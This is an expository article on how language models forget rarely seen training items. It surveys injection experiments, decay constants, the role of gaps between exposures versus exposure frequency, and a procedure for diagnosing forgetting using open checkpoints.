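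This probably matters little in ordinary pretraining, where the text is shuffled, but it matters more in experiments on forgetting. If an experiment cycles through a fixed list of items, a researcher could measure less forgetting late in the gap than halfway through, and might wrongly conclude that exposures don't fade. Inserting the test item into fresh text at regular intervals avoids this problem, because the text around it never repeats.

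### When exposures stop

Fine-tuning ends the exposures of many items at once. From then on, the time since last exposure grows equally for every item missing from the new data, so these gaps differ only by the time that had passed before fine-tuning began. In the decay model, 500 steps of fine-tuning multiply the strength of every absent item by 0.61. A formerly frequent item that started at 0.98 falls to 0.59, and a rare one that started at 0.23 falls to 0.14. Both lose the same proportion of their strength, so the formerly frequent item loses more in absolute terms.

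Fine-tuning therefore removes the difference in gaps that the argument depends on. Rare items may still be forgotten more, because they are more likely to be absent from the fine-tuning data. Medical text, for example, still contains "because" and "although", and each appearance refreshes what the model learned about them, but it may never mention a minor river in Peru.

Absence from the training data can also harm a token directly, apart from any fading. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, studied tokens that never appear in the fine-tuning data. Each training step raises the predicted probability of the token that came next and lowers the probabilities of all the others. A token that appears occasionally is pushed both ways, but an absent one is only pushed down. These pushes are tiny, but Adam, the standard training algorithm, scales each weight's update by the recent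 size of its gradients, so small, steady pushes produce full-sized updates to the token's output vector.

Adam includes a constant that limits this scaling. Han and colleagues raised it for the output vectors alone, which removed 39–68% of the forgetting in the seven of eight settings where training was stable. Correcting the shifted output vectors afterwards recovered less than 5%. On this account, a token is forgotten because it is missing from the new data, and its frequency in the old data need not matter.

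### The spacing effect in people

People remember material better when they spread out their study than when they cram. Psychologists call this the spacing effect, and it seems to contradict the claim that longer gaps between exposures hurt retention.

Part of the conflict comes from the word "gap". Repeating a list ten times in one evening each month leaves very short gaps within the evening and then a long one, much like showing a network an item ten times in a row every 1,000 steps. Repeating the list every three days is more like showing the item once every 100 steps. The spread-out schedule does better in the decay model, by 0.83 to 0.37, and the evidence on people also supports it.

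The decay model still conflicts with results from people when the test comes at a fixed delay after the last exposure. In the model, two exposures back to back raise an item from 0 to 0.75. Two exposures 1,000 steps apart raise it only to 0.59, because much of the gain from the first has faded before the second. Both items then decay at the same rate, so the crammed item stays ahead at every later test. People tested after a long delay tend to remember the spaced item better.

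The likely reason is that the decay model keeps *T* constant, while human memories become more durable. *Unbounded Human Learning* (2016) uses a version of the exponential forgetting curve in which the chance of recalling an item is

exp(−θ*d*/*s*)

Here *d* is the time since the last review, θ is the item's difficulty and *s* is the strength of the memory, so a stronger memory fades more slowly. Practical review schedules rely on this. *Naturally Rehearsing Passwords* (2013) describes a study in which seven people learned 35,000 Polish–English word pairs over 18 months, while the researchers looked for the best times to review each pair. The resulting rule multiplies the interval after every review.

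Slower fading produces a spacing effect if a delayed review strengthens a memory more than an immediate one. Suppose a first study session gives a word a decay time of two days. Repeating the word at once leaves the decay time at two days, but repeating it a day later raises it to five. A week after the second session, the chance of recall is 3% for the crammed word and 25% for the spaced one. These invented numbers illustrate how a gap can lower recall at first but raise it later.

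Networks may become more resistant to forgetting in a similar way. Yang and colleagues found that a model's internal representation of an article changed less from one round to the next as training went on. Hetherington and Seidenberg's network retained the ones facts much longer after learning them alongside later problems. If repeated exposure lengthens the decay time, frequent items should be forgotten less both because they return sooner and because they fade more slowly.

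But a longer gap might also make the next exposure more effective, in which case moderately longer gaps need not hurt. This benefit requires the network to still retain some of what it learned about the item when the item returns. The argument that longer gaps cause more forgetting is therefore strongest for gaps much longer than the decay time, where the next exposure has almost nothing to build on.

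## Forgetting measured between exposures in language models

The 1,000-step decay time in the decay model was invented. Researchers can measure forgetting in a real language model by adding a text to its training data at a known step and testing the model on that text as training continues.

### The injection method

The researchers start from a checkpoint partway through training, with the state of the training algorithm and the data the model was due to see next. They train the model on one batch containing a text it has never seen, then resume ordinary training. They test the model on the text before this exposure, soon after it, and at intervals from then on. Plotting the scores against the number of steps since the exposure gives a forgetting curve.

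A model can often predict part of a text it has never seen, so researchers need a baseline to separate retention from good guessing. They can use the model's own score before the exposure, or the score of a twin model trained on the same data without the text. They also need to choose where the curve starts. Adam spreads the effect of each example over many steps, so a test immediately after the exposure misses part of the gain. Hoyeon Chang and colleagues, who proposed the learnability threshold, started the curve at the highest score in the 50 steps after each exposure.

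### The first curves

Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, trained models of several sizes many times over on 103 million tokens of Wikipedia text. Partway through, they trained the models once on a held-out batch from the same collection. They counted a token as memorized if it was the model's top prediction. The share of memorized tokens in the batch fell quickly afterwards, then levelled off at a higher value for larger models.

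They also repeated the exposures in a model with 125 million parameters. Injecting the batch several times raised the floor by about 0.01. Spacing out the repetitions changed the floor by only about 0.001, however long the gaps were.

This result is weak evidence that gaps don't matter, because the floor shows what remains long after the last exposure, when any advantage from shorter gaps has had time to fade. The argument about rare items concerns what remains when the next exposure arrives. The floor is also a raw share of correct guesses. Larger models guess more of any text correctly, including text they have never seen, so the floor would probably rise with size even if no model retained anything. The models' perplexity on the batch, a measure based on the loss, often kept getting worse after the share of correct guesses had settled, so they were still forgetting in a way that a count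 of top guesses could not detect.

*Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models* (Orhan, 2023) uses tests from psychology. Orhan showed GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, 600 sentences from recent blog posts three times each, then continued training it on sentences from news articles. For recall, the model had to complete a sentence from its first half. For recognition, its loss had to be lower on the studied sentence than on another one, such as a paraphrase.

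Recall dropped steeply over about the first ten updates and then declined slowly. After 100,000 updates it was still above chance, and the model could reproduce some sentences almost perfectly. Recognition declined much less. Recall of random word sequences fell to chance after about ten updates, yet the model could still tell the sequences it had studied from ones it hadn't.

If ordinary pretraining worked this way, models would lose most of their verbatim recall of even a fairly frequent item before seeing it again. A gap of 1,000 steps would cause only slightly more forgetting than a gap of 100. But Orhan's experiment is closer to fine-tuning. The study sentences came in a block, the later text came from a different source, and he chose the learning rate and batch size that gave the best memory performance. A version of the model with very little pretraining behaved similarly, so the pattern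 doesn't depend on how far pretraining had gone.

### Decay constants

In 2024, Hoyeon Chang and colleagues measured forgetting during the pretraining of OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They wrote 120 passages about invented entities, such as a government of Mars. They trained the model on 40 of them ten times each, word for word, 100 steps apart. They used the same schedule for another 40 but paraphrased them each time, and they included the last 40 only once. They then continued training for another 1,500 steps on ordinary text.

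The probability of the right answer jumped after each exposure and fell until the next, as the decay model predicts. The language model learned the most from the first exposure and roughly the same amount from each later one, so it showed no sign of the savings that would make each new exposure more effective than the last.

To describe the forgetting, they calculated retention as the share of the total gain in log-probability that was still there *t* steps after the last exposure. Retention fell in a nearly straight line when plotted against the logarithm of *t*:

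retention at *t*₂ ≈ retention at *t*₁ − *a* · log(*t*₂/*t*₁)

The decay constant *a* is the slope of that line. For the 7-billion-parameter model midway through pretraining, *a* was 0.25 for the repeated passages. If the logarithm is base 10, as the paper's other figures imply, the model lost a quarter of the original gain each time the number of steps grew tenfold. The line reached zero at about 105 billion tokens, or 25,000 steps. The middle column of the table, next to the decay model's exponential curve, is calculated from this slope and zero point.

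| Steps since last exposure | Retention on the measured line | Retention in the decay model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

On the measured line, an item with a gap of 1,000 steps still does worse than one with a gap of 100, but the difference is 0.25, compared with 0.53 on an exponential curve. Real forgetting therefore seems to lower performance on rare items less sharply than exponential forgetting would.

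The last row and the learnability threshold are both extrapolations. The measurements stopped after 1,500 steps, and Hoyeon Chang and colleagues inferred the threshold by extending the line to zero, about 17 times further than they had measured. They called the relationship a power law, but a true power law never reaches zero, so it has no such threshold. GPT-J still recalled some sentences after 100,000 updates, which also suggests that some of what a model learns can last beyond any such threshold. Chang and colleagues always used a gap of 100 steps, so they never tested whether a longer gap stops a model from learning a fact.

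Forgetting was slower for paraphrased passages (decay constant 0.21) than for repeated ones (0.25). It was also slower late in pretraining (0.20), but only because the learning rate had fallen by then. With the same learning rate at every checkpoint, forgetting was no slower at the late checkpoint than at the others.

Forgetting seemed much faster with a smaller batch. When the batch was cut to a sixteenth of its size, the line reached zero after 2.8 billion tokens instead of 105 billion, a 37-fold drop. In training steps the drop was much smaller, from about 25,000 to about 10,700. Most of the drop in tokens arises because the same amount of text takes 16 times as many steps with the smaller batch. Batch size therefore matters to a rare item mainly because smaller batches put more steps between its exposures.

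### Does it matter when the exposure came?

If models forget, a finished model should remember text from early in its training less well than text from late in its training. For several years, the evidence on this was contradictory. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (Tyler Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2023) cites a study of the Pythia models by Biderman and colleagues, which found that the step at which a model saw an example did not affect whether the model memorized it. But *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) cites 2024 work in which models progressively forgot earlier data unless they saw it again.

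In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch after inserting book passages, biographies and test questions into the training data up to 256 times each. For six 1-billion-parameter models, they inserted the texts only during particular phases of pretraining. The models could forget texts that stopped appearing, and inserting texts early reduced how much of them the finished model had memorized.

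They also compared training sets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, and the same text was memorized better from the smaller set. A text inserted 16 times appears on average every 6 billion tokens in the smaller set and every 31 billion in the larger, so the gaps are five times longer for the same number of exposures. The longer gaps could explain part of the difference but not all of it, because texts that appeared only once, and so had no gap between exposures, were also memorized less well from the larger set. A larger training set also gives the model more to store and usually more training after the last exposure.

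Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, largely resolved the contradiction. They repeated OLMo 2 1B's final training stage, which covers 50 billion tokens in 23,852 updates. They paired documents of similar length and difficulty and inserted one from each pair, chosen at random. For comparison, they used the Allen Institute's released run, which had the same data in the same order except for the inserted documents. They count a 2023 study by Jagielski and colleagues, which tracked how models forget individual training examples, among the closest earlier work.

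At the end of training, a single exposure had raised the average probability of each token in a document by about 2%. The increase was about as large for documents inserted early as for those inserted late, which matches the Pythia result. On its own, this suggests that the model forgot nothing over 45 billion tokens.

But Banaei and colleagues also tested the model every 1,000 updates, and these tests showed large losses. This is how they cancelled out:

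| When the model saw the document | Gain at the first test afterwards (log-probability per token) | Share left at the end | Gain at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before update 4,000 | 0.084 | 21% | about 0.018 |
| After update 20,000 | 0.022 | 82% | about 0.018 |

The learning rate fell steadily to zero over this stage. Early documents changed the weights a lot but then lost most of their effect, while late documents changed them little but had little time to lose it. These differences balanced out, but would not have under a different schedule. The same balance may have occurred in Pythia, though Banaei and colleagues did not test those models. A finding that position makes no difference to the finished model is therefore very weak evidence about forgetting.

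Across all the documents, the model still had 68% of the gain when it had trained for another 1,000 to 2,000 updates. That share was down to 39% between 4,000 and 6,000 updates after the first test, and to 19% between 12,000 and 16,000. These figures overstate retention because the first test came, on average, about 500 updates after the exposure, when the steepest part of the loss was over. With the same late start, Hoyeon Chang and colleagues' line predicts 72%, 41% and 15%. The agreement is surprisingly close given that the model and texts were different and the gaps were up to ten times longer than the ones they measured, though some of it may be luck.

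The line fits the earliest documents less well. It predicts that about 3% of the gain from seeing a document once should remain after more than 20,000 updates, but 21% remained. The falling learning rate probably explains much of the difference, because late updates overwrite less.

### Repeated exposures

Banaei and colleagues inserted some scientific papers more than once, with the copies spread over the stage. The final gain was 0.023 for one copy, 0.080 for four and 0.726 for 32, roughly in proportion to the number of copies. When they instead put four copies of each of 60 papers within 1% of the run, or about 240 updates, the gain was 0.076, close to the 0.080 for four copies spread over the stage.

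In this test, lengthening the gaps between copies about a hundredfold made almost no difference. This is consistent with the decay model, in which closely spaced exposures do worse because memory strength has a maximum. Four copies of a long paper raised the probability of each token by only about 8%, far from that maximum. When exposures simply add up and each fades independently, spacing them out brings no benefit on average. The gap should matter more for short items that a model can learn almost completely from a few exposures, such as a name or a date.

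The experiment also showed that comparing the retrained model with the twin is not enough to isolate memory of a specific paper. Papers that Banaei and colleagues never inserted were also more probable under the retrained model than under the twin, by 0.042 per token. That is nearly twice the direct effect of one exposure, and it probably comes mostly from the thousands of similar papers that they did insert. To separate this effect from memory, they compared each inserted paper with its uninserted partner. The effect also supports the idea that related text can strengthen a rare item during a gap.

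After the full official fine-tuning sequence, which starts with 13,466 updates on example conversations, the model still had 89% of its average gain. But the gain for each pair of documents correlated only weakly (0.32) with its gain before fine-tuning, so which documents the model remembered changed much more than the average shows.

### Do frequent items hold up better?

The injection experiments mostly treat every item the same, so they can't show whether rare items are forgotten more in ordinary training. Tyler Chang, Tu and Bergen looked for this pattern without injecting anything. They trained five models with 124 million parameters on the same text in different orders, saving 222 checkpoints from each. At every checkpoint they measured the surprisal of a million tokens, meaning how unlikely each token was under the model given the text before it. They scored each token's "forgettability"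 by adding up all the increases in its smoothed surprisal curve over training.

Models forgot frequent tokens less, but frequency explained only 8.3% of the variation in forgettability (*R*² = 0.083). A token's probability given the four tokens before it, estimated from sequence counts in the training data, explained a further 14.9%. Models can therefore forget a common word in an unusual phrase more than its overall frequency suggests. All the features tested explained only 27.2% together.

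This supports the gap argument less than it first appears to, because the million tokens came from text that the models had never trained on. A rise in surprise on one token shows that the model's predictions changed, but the change can still improve its predictions overall. The rises also came at similar points in all five runs. For a typical token, the curve from a second run was closer to the curve from the first than 99.93% of other tokens' curves were. If an unusually long gap had caused a rise, the rise should have come at a different point in each run, because each run had its own random order. A stage of development common to all the runs explains the rises better.

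The frequency effect could still come partly from the average gaps between exposures, which were the same in every run. But rarer tokens also have fewer exposures, and this study cannot separate the effects of gap length and exposure count.

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) found something close to the opposite in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*. They studied passages that the fully trained Pythia models could continue word for word, and separated those with more than five copies in the training data from those with five or fewer. At each saved checkpoint, they calculated how one training step would change the loss on each passage, and split that change into the part due to the passage itself and the part due to the rest of the batch.

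From about step 256, training on the rest of the data increasingly weakened the model's memory of passages with many copies, but it had almost no effect on average on passages with few copies. Eichin and colleagues concluded that the frequent passages needed the many copies to repair constant damage, while the rare ones were stored in directions that other training hardly touched.

This contradicts the assumption that frequent and rare items fade at the same rate, but it doesn't show that rare items are safe. Eichin and colleagues chose passages that the finished model had memorized. A passage with many copies can be damaged regularly and still qualify, because each new copy repairs it. A rare passage with the same damage would have been lost by the end of training and left out of the sample. The rare passages in the study may therefore have survived because they resist forgetting. The study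 also sampled only 32 passages of each kind.

### What an average score hides

Liao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Forgetting in Large Language Model Pre-Training*, trained a version of GPT-2 on 490 million tokens and then tested the finished model on samples from each part of that data. Its perplexity was about the same on early text as on late text. When they repeated the training with some rehearsal of old text, perplexity improved from 304 to 281, which they took as indirect evidence of forgetting. That inference is weak because rehearsal also gives a model extra practice, which could help even without any forgetting.

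In their next, more informative experiment, they trained a smaller GPT-2 on about 13 billion tokens from one general collection of text, then on about 49 billion from a similar one. Perplexity on the first collection kept improving while the model trained on the second, with almost no sign of forgetting at the switch. They then chose entities that were more common in the first collection than in the second, gave the model the 32 tokens leading up to one of these entities, and checked whether the entity's name appeared in the next 32 tokens it wrote. The rate at which the name appeared dropped markedly at the switch and recovered only slowly.

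The two measures differ because most tokens are common words, which the model kept practicing as it trained on the second collection. A model can forget many names while its average loss improves. This also helps explain why the other studies seem to conflict. Orhan's recall test required the exact words, and scores collapsed within ten updates. Banaei and colleagues measured average probability over whole documents and could detect a faint trace of earlier training for thousands of updates.

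Entities that became rarer in the second collection had both fewer exposures and longer gaps between them. Liao and colleagues' result shows that a model forgets names when they appear less often in its training data, but it can't show how much of the forgetting came from the gaps.

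## Testing the gap while holding frequency fixed

Comparing rare items with frequent ones can't show how much harm long gaps do, because rare items also get fewer exposures. Suppose a network never forgets, and each exposure closes 0.1% of the distance between an item's strength and 1. Over a million steps, an item that appears every 1,000 steps gets 1,000 exposures and reaches a strength of 0.63. One that appears every 100 steps gets 10,000 exposures and reaches almost exactly 1, so the network does much worse on the rare item without having forgotten anything.

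A fair test changes the gap between exposures and keeps their number the same, but this is hard to do without also changing the length of training. An item that appears on 100 separate steps, 1,000 steps apart, needs 100,000 steps of training. Making the gaps ten times longer requires either training for a million steps or grouping the 100 exposures into ten steps of ten. Wei and colleagues trained for longer, so their model also had more text to learn. Tirumala and colleagues saw almost no effect of spacing, but they measured only what remained long after the last repetition. Huang and colleagues kept the length of training fixed and grouped the examples, first in a small artificial network and then in language models.

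### Which features fit in a small network

The artificial network learns 32 tasks at once from lists of 1,024 random numbers. Each task has its own stretch of the list, and the network must reproduce the first number in that stretch at full size and each later one scaled down further. All the tasks share one hidden layer, which is too small to carry all the numbers, but each task has its own output weights.

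Huang and colleagues call each number that a task needs a feature. A feature's strength is how much the loss on its task falls once the network captures it. If the task makes up a small share of the examples, the average loss over all examples falls by only that share of the strength. They call this product the feature's utility:

utility = task frequency × feature strength

A network with *N* hidden units can represent *N* features, and it reaches the lowest average loss by keeping the *N* with the highest utility. For example, two tasks might make up 92% and 8% of the examples, with features of strengths 1, 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16.

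| Feature | Frequency | Strength | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common task, feature 1 | 0.92 | 1 | 0.920 |
| Common task, feature 2 | 0.92 | 0.250 | 0.230 |
| Common task, feature 3 | 0.92 | 0.111 | 0.102 |
| Rare task, feature 1 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.080 |
| Common task, feature 4 | 0.92 | 0.063 | 0.058 |

A network with three hidden units keeps three features of the common task and none of the rare one. With a fourth unit, it also learns the rare task's strongest feature.

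The trained networks kept the features that this ranking predicts. Six of them trained for a million steps instead of 100,000 and still didn't learn the tasks they had no room for. When Huang and colleagues gave some tasks more features than others, a rare task with a few strong features could rank above a more common task with many weak ones.

A task's utility depends on how often it appears overall, not on how its exposures are spaced. A small network could therefore fail on a rare task because it lacks the capacity to learn it, however its exposures are spaced.

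### The pull of the common tasks

The gap matters if training on common tasks undoes what the network has just learned about a rare one. Huang and colleagues proved a limit on how strongly the common tasks can change the hidden layer:

size of the common tasks' gradient ≤ 2√(*S* × *R*)

Here *S* is the highest utility of any common feature, and *R* is the total utility of the common features that the network hasn't captured. A wider network captures more common features, which lowers *R*. If *R* falls to a hundredth of its value, the limit falls to a tenth.

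This is only an upper limit, and it doesn't fully explain why wide networks keep rare tasks. A narrow network that has converged to its best set of features also has a common-task gradient of zero, even if it has left much unlearned. Narrow and wide networks differ in what happens when rare examples push them away from that point.

Suppose a rare example tilts one hidden unit by a small angle θ, away from the weakest common feature that the network has kept and toward a rare feature. The average loss changes by

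(weakest kept utility − rare utility) × sin²θ

With three units in the example above, the weakest kept utility is 0.102 and the rare feature's is 0.080. The tilt raises the loss, so later training reverses it. With four units all serving the common task, the weakest kept utility is 0.058, so the tilt lowers the loss and the rare feature takes over the unit.

When the tilt raises the loss, steps on the common task straighten the unit before the next rare exposure, so the network is in the update-and-forget loop. The lowest utility among the features the network keeps also determines how fast the tilt fades during the gap, when only the common task acts on the unit. With the learning rate of 0.0005 from the earlier one-neuron example, plain gradient descent would give a decay time *T* of about 9,800 steps at a utility of 0.102 and about 17,000 at 0.058. Wider networks keep common features with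 lower utility, so they forget rare features more slowly.

### Withholding the rare task

To test the effect of the gap alone, Huang and colleagues withheld the rarest task for *G* steps, then put all the examples it would normally have had in those steps into one batch. This kept the task's frequency, and so its utility, the same in every run. The task made up about 0.06% of the examples and each batch held 512, so it normally appeared about once every three steps. The combined batch contained about 20 examples of the task with *G* = 64 and nearly 400, more than three quarters of the batch, with *G* = 1,280.

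They measured how much of the rare task the hidden layer carried, on a scale where 0 is what random weights would carry and 1 is the whole task. At the end of training, this measure was lower for longer gaps at every width they tested, and it fell much more steeply in narrow networks. At the longest gap, narrow networks learned something from each injection and lost nearly all of it before the next, while wide networks kept enough to build on. The narrowest networks learned the task only when the gaps were short, if at all. Performance on the frequent tasks barely changed with the gap, so longer gaps weren't simply making training worse for everything.

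Changing the gap while holding frequency fixed gives much better evidence for the gap argument than comparing rare and frequent tasks. If the narrow networks had failed only because they lacked capacity, changing the gap would have made no difference.

### The same test in language models

Huang and colleagues then trained OLMo models with roughly 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They added a task that ordinary text doesn't contain, based on a hidden order they assigned to 100 randomly chosen tokens. Each example consisted of two of these tokens and a label that showed whether the first came before the second, such as "address analyze pony", where "pony" is the label. They used half of the 10,000 possible examples for training and the other half for testing, so a model that did well on the test had worked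 out the order and not just memorized examples.

They first varied the frequency of the task's examples, from about 1,000 in every batch to one every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the task when it was rare. With 10 to 100 examples per batch, models of different sizes that were equally good at ordinary text had about the same loss on the task. With one example per batch, the smaller models fell behind one by one, and their loss on the task stopped improving at different levels.

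Huang and colleagues held frequency fixed by injecting *N* examples every *N* batches, with *N* set to 1, 10, 20, 50 or 100, so every run averaged one example per batch. The models ended up with a higher loss on the task when the gaps were long, and with almost the same loss at the shorter gaps. The paper gives no figures for this effect, so the result supports the argument that gaps matter but doesn't show how much.

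The result also covers only gaps of up to 100 steps, while an obscure fact may go thousands of steps without appearing. The models were learning a rule rather than individual facts, which might respond differently to the same schedule. A batch with 100 different examples can teach a lot about a hidden order, but 100 copies of one person's birthday mostly repeat the same information.

### Gradient interference by model size

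Huang and colleagues also looked for the interference directly, in runs with 100 examples every 100 batches. They studied neurons in the first layer, which had the largest effect on the models' answers. Eichin and colleagues likewise found that the lower layers of the Pythia models are the most involved in memorizing and forgetting.

For each step, they used all 10,000 examples to calculate the gradient that would best teach the task. They then measured its cosine similarity to the gradient that the batch actually produced. Cosine similarity is 1 if two gradients point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they point in opposite directions. They also calculated the similarity for the ordinary text alone.

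| Model | Whole batch, when it contained the task | Ordinary text alone |
|---|---|---|
| 20M | Swung widely from batch to batch | 0.10 ± 0.09 |
| 300M | 0.04 ± 0.04 | Near zero |
| 1B | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.00008 ± 0.02 |

The entry for ordinary text in the 300M model comes from a description of the graph in The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills that small ones*. In the 1B model, ordinary text had almost no effect along the task direction, while batches containing the task clearly pushed the right way. In the 20M model, ordinary text pushed along the task direction about as strongly as the injected examples did in larger models.

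The average of 0.10 is positive, which by itself would mean that ordinary text was helping the small model learn the task. The evidence of interference is the size of the swings, which Huang and colleagues attribute to random collisions. Some of the difference between models follows from their size, because two unrelated lists of numbers line up by chance more often when the lists are short. Each neuron in this layer takes 192 inputs in the 20M model and 2,048 in the 1B model. If the comparison covered the same number of neurons in both, chance alone would make the swings about three times larger in the small model. This is consistent with the theory, which holds that small models suffer from collisions caused by a lack of room. But it means that the measurement gives little evidence about what kind of text does the damage.

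Huang and colleagues call their language-model results supporting evidence. They did not test larger models or models trained on far more data than usual for their size. They chose frequencies similar to those of tasks learned in ordinary pretraining, and much rarer tasks might behave differently. They also don't claim to fully explain why larger models learn more, since larger models can represent more and make better use of the same data.

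### Separating the gain from the decay

The matched-frequency test has a confound, because lengthening the gap also packs the same total number of examples into fewer batches. All 100 examples in a packed batch produce their gradients from the same weights, so no example's gradient reflects what the model learned from the others. Both of Huang and colleagues' experiments used a version of Adam, whose scaling keeps a batch with 100 examples of the task from changing the weights 100 times as much as a batch with one. The model could therefore learn less in total from packed examples and perform worse at longer gaps even if it forgot nothing.

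The bias could also go the other way. A single example among about a thousand other sequences may barely affect a small model, while a hundred together have an effect larger than the noise.

To settle this, a researcher must measure the gain at each injection separately from the decay afterwards. In the invented figures below, both long-gap items score 0.18 just before the next exposure.

| Item | Before the exposure | Just after it | Before the next one | Share of the gain kept |
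|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short gap | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 80% |
| Long gap, weak gain | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 80% |
| Long gap, fast decay | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 20% |

Only the long-gap item that kept 20% of its gain was forgotten more, and a test taken only before the next exposure can't distinguish it from the other long-gap item.

Huang and colleagues tracked gain and decay separately in the artificial network, where narrow networks clearly learned from each injection and then lost what they had learned. For the language models, they compared gaps only by the loss on the task, so the confound remains there.

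In their injection experiments, Hoyeon Chang and colleagues measured effectivity separately from retention, which was described earlier. Effectivity is the rise in the log-probability of the right answer from just before an exposure to its highest point in the next 50 steps. The two measures can move in opposite directions. With a smaller batch, for example, each exposure taught the model more, but the model tended to forget faster. Word-for-word repetition also produced larger gains than paraphrasing, but faster forgetting had cancelled most of that advantage by the end of the experiment.

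Researchers can also reduce the confound through the experiment's design. They can spread ten examples over ten consecutive steps instead of putting them into one batch, so that each example changes the weights separately. They can also inject ten examples at a time in every run, but every 100 steps in one and every 1,000 in another, and compare the models after the same number of injections. The run with 1,000-step gaps takes longer, so the comparison also needs controls for whatever else changes during the extra training.

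### Matching the total is not enough

Studies of rehearsal often vary the timing of old material while keeping its total amount fixed. *When to Review* (Atreya, Batra and colleagues, 2026) adapts a flashcard scheduling rule. Each time the model predicts a passage well, the wait before the passage's next appearance grows, first from 1 step to 6 and then by a factor that starts at about 2.5. A passage the model predicts badly is due again on the next step.

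They tested the method on TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, while training it on recent changes to Wikipedia. Without rehearsal, its accuracy on questions about the older text fell from 54.3% to 11.7%. With about 20% old passages, accuracy was 25.2% when the passages were chosen at random and 49.0% when the scheduling rule chose them at the same nominal share. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy was 46.2% with random rehearsal and 51.6% with scheduled rehearsal.

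This shows that the choice and timing of rehearsal can matter a great deal, but it isn't a matched-frequency test, because the rule rehearses hard passages more often than easy ones. Another run always rehearsed the hardest passages and reached only 27.4%, so favouring hard passages doesn't explain the gain, though the extra exposures for passages that needed them might. The questions follow the format of MMLU, a standard test with four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%. Since one model scored only 11.7%, something besides missing knowledge was probably affecting its answers.

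*FOREVER* (2026) compares schedules that use the same amount of rehearsal. On a sequence of language tasks, a small Qwen model did best when the intervals between rehearsals grew over time, and worse when they stayed equal or shrank. But the comparison changes the order of short and long gaps and doesn't show what happens when all the gaps get longer.

### A procedure for diagnosing a drop

Suppose a model at step 50,000 can't name the country that a minor river flows through, and someone blames forgetting.

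The researcher should first check whether the model ever did better. An earlier checkpoint should correctly answer several differently worded questions, or at least assign the right answer a clearly higher probability than the later one does. A pass-or-fail test can miss an item in the update-and-forget loop, because the model may learn a little from each exposure without ever learning enough to answer correctly. Probabilities are more sensitive. In one of Wei and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter models, the loss showed that the model remembered Wikipedia passages it had seen four times, whereas a test of word-for-word reproduction detected nothing until 16 copies.

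Next, the researcher lists every training step whose data mentioned the river's country, in any wording. The list shows the number of exposures, the gaps between them and the time since the last one. If the list is empty, the model could not have learned the fact directly, and a correct answer at an earlier checkpoint was probably a guess or an inference from other facts.

The river fact should then be compared with items that have the same number of exposures but different gaps. These items should be about as hard to predict before training and have similar numbers of related facts and competing answers. For example, a fact about a river in France gets more support from the rest of the data than one about a river in Suriname. Nobody can match items on every relevant feature, so random assignment to schedules is better when the researcher controls the training data. Wei and colleagues randomized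 the number of copies, assigning texts to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They also removed 7,540 documents that matched these texts from the rest of the data, so that hidden copies wouldn't add exposures.

Researchers should give the model the same test just before and just after each exposure, or as close as the checkpoints allow. A single test at the end of training mostly reflects how recently the model saw the item. Wei and colleagues found that models memorized texts better when all the copies were inserted in the last quarter of training than when the same number of copies was spread over the whole run.

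Finally, the test needs two sets of controls. Frequent items show whether the whole model got worse. Items the model never trained on show how much its predictions changed for other reasons, such as getting better at geography. If the river's log-probability rose by 0.5 while that of similar untrained rivers rose by 0.3, the exposures account for a gain of about 0.2. A later drop counts as forgetting only if it reduces that 0.2 gain.

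One river is not enough because scores on a single item vary from checkpoint to checkpoint for many reasons. The researcher needs dozens or hundreds of items in each group and should report the average gain and average share kept for each gap length.

### Using open checkpoints when retraining is impossible

Most researchers can't afford to train a large model twice. Some developers release enough material to run much of this procedure without retraining.

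Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, borrowed a method from economics called difference-in-differences. It compares the change in a group that received some treatment with the change in a group that did not:

effect = (trained text after − trained text before) − (untrained text after − untrained text before)

Here the treatment is one exposure, and each term is an average log-probability. The method assumes that the two groups' averages would have changed by the same amount if the model had trained on neither group. Shuffling makes this assumption reasonable because it randomizes when each text appears.

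They applied it to the Pythia models trained on data with duplicates removed, where most passages appeared only once in the first pass. The sample had about 14,300 passages from the training data and 2,000 that the models never trained on. The gain from an exposure was larger early in training, when the learning rate was high. It lasted longer in larger models, and the smallest one, with 70 million parameters, showed no detectable lasting effect. In models that did show one, the effect levelled off about 25,000 steps after the exposure. By the end of the first pass, the models remembered the most recent passages best.

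*Pythia* (2023), in contrast, found that training order had little effect on which passages the models memorized. Lesci and colleagues suspect that different measures and statistical methods explain the disagreement.

The method can't measure forgetting over short gaps, because the Pythia checkpoints it uses are 1,000 steps apart. On average, the first checkpoint after an exposure comes about 500 steps later, and by then the model may already have lost much of what it gained from that exposure. The estimates also apply to groups of passages, not to individual ones.

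Shuffled training data also allows a natural version of the matched-frequency test. Among facts that appear exactly ten times, some will have long gaps between exposures and others short ones, by chance. A researcher who knows the order of the data can sort these facts by the length of their latest gap and compare their scores at a checkpoint just before the next exposure. The researcher also has to match the number of exposures up to that checkpoint, since a fact with a long gap may have had fewer by then, even though the totals for the whole run are equal.

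*Olmo 3* (2025) comes with all its intermediate checkpoints and the actual tokens used for pretraining, which makes this kind of comparison possible. Finding the exposures requires a search tool such as infini-gram, which counts exact sequences of tokens in very large collections of text. Huang and colleagues used it to estimate how often certain kinds of number problems appear in pretraining. Exact searches miss rewordings, so the counts are lower bounds, and researchers should try several phrasings. They should also read a sample of the matches to catch false ones, such as a town that shares its name with the river they are searching for.

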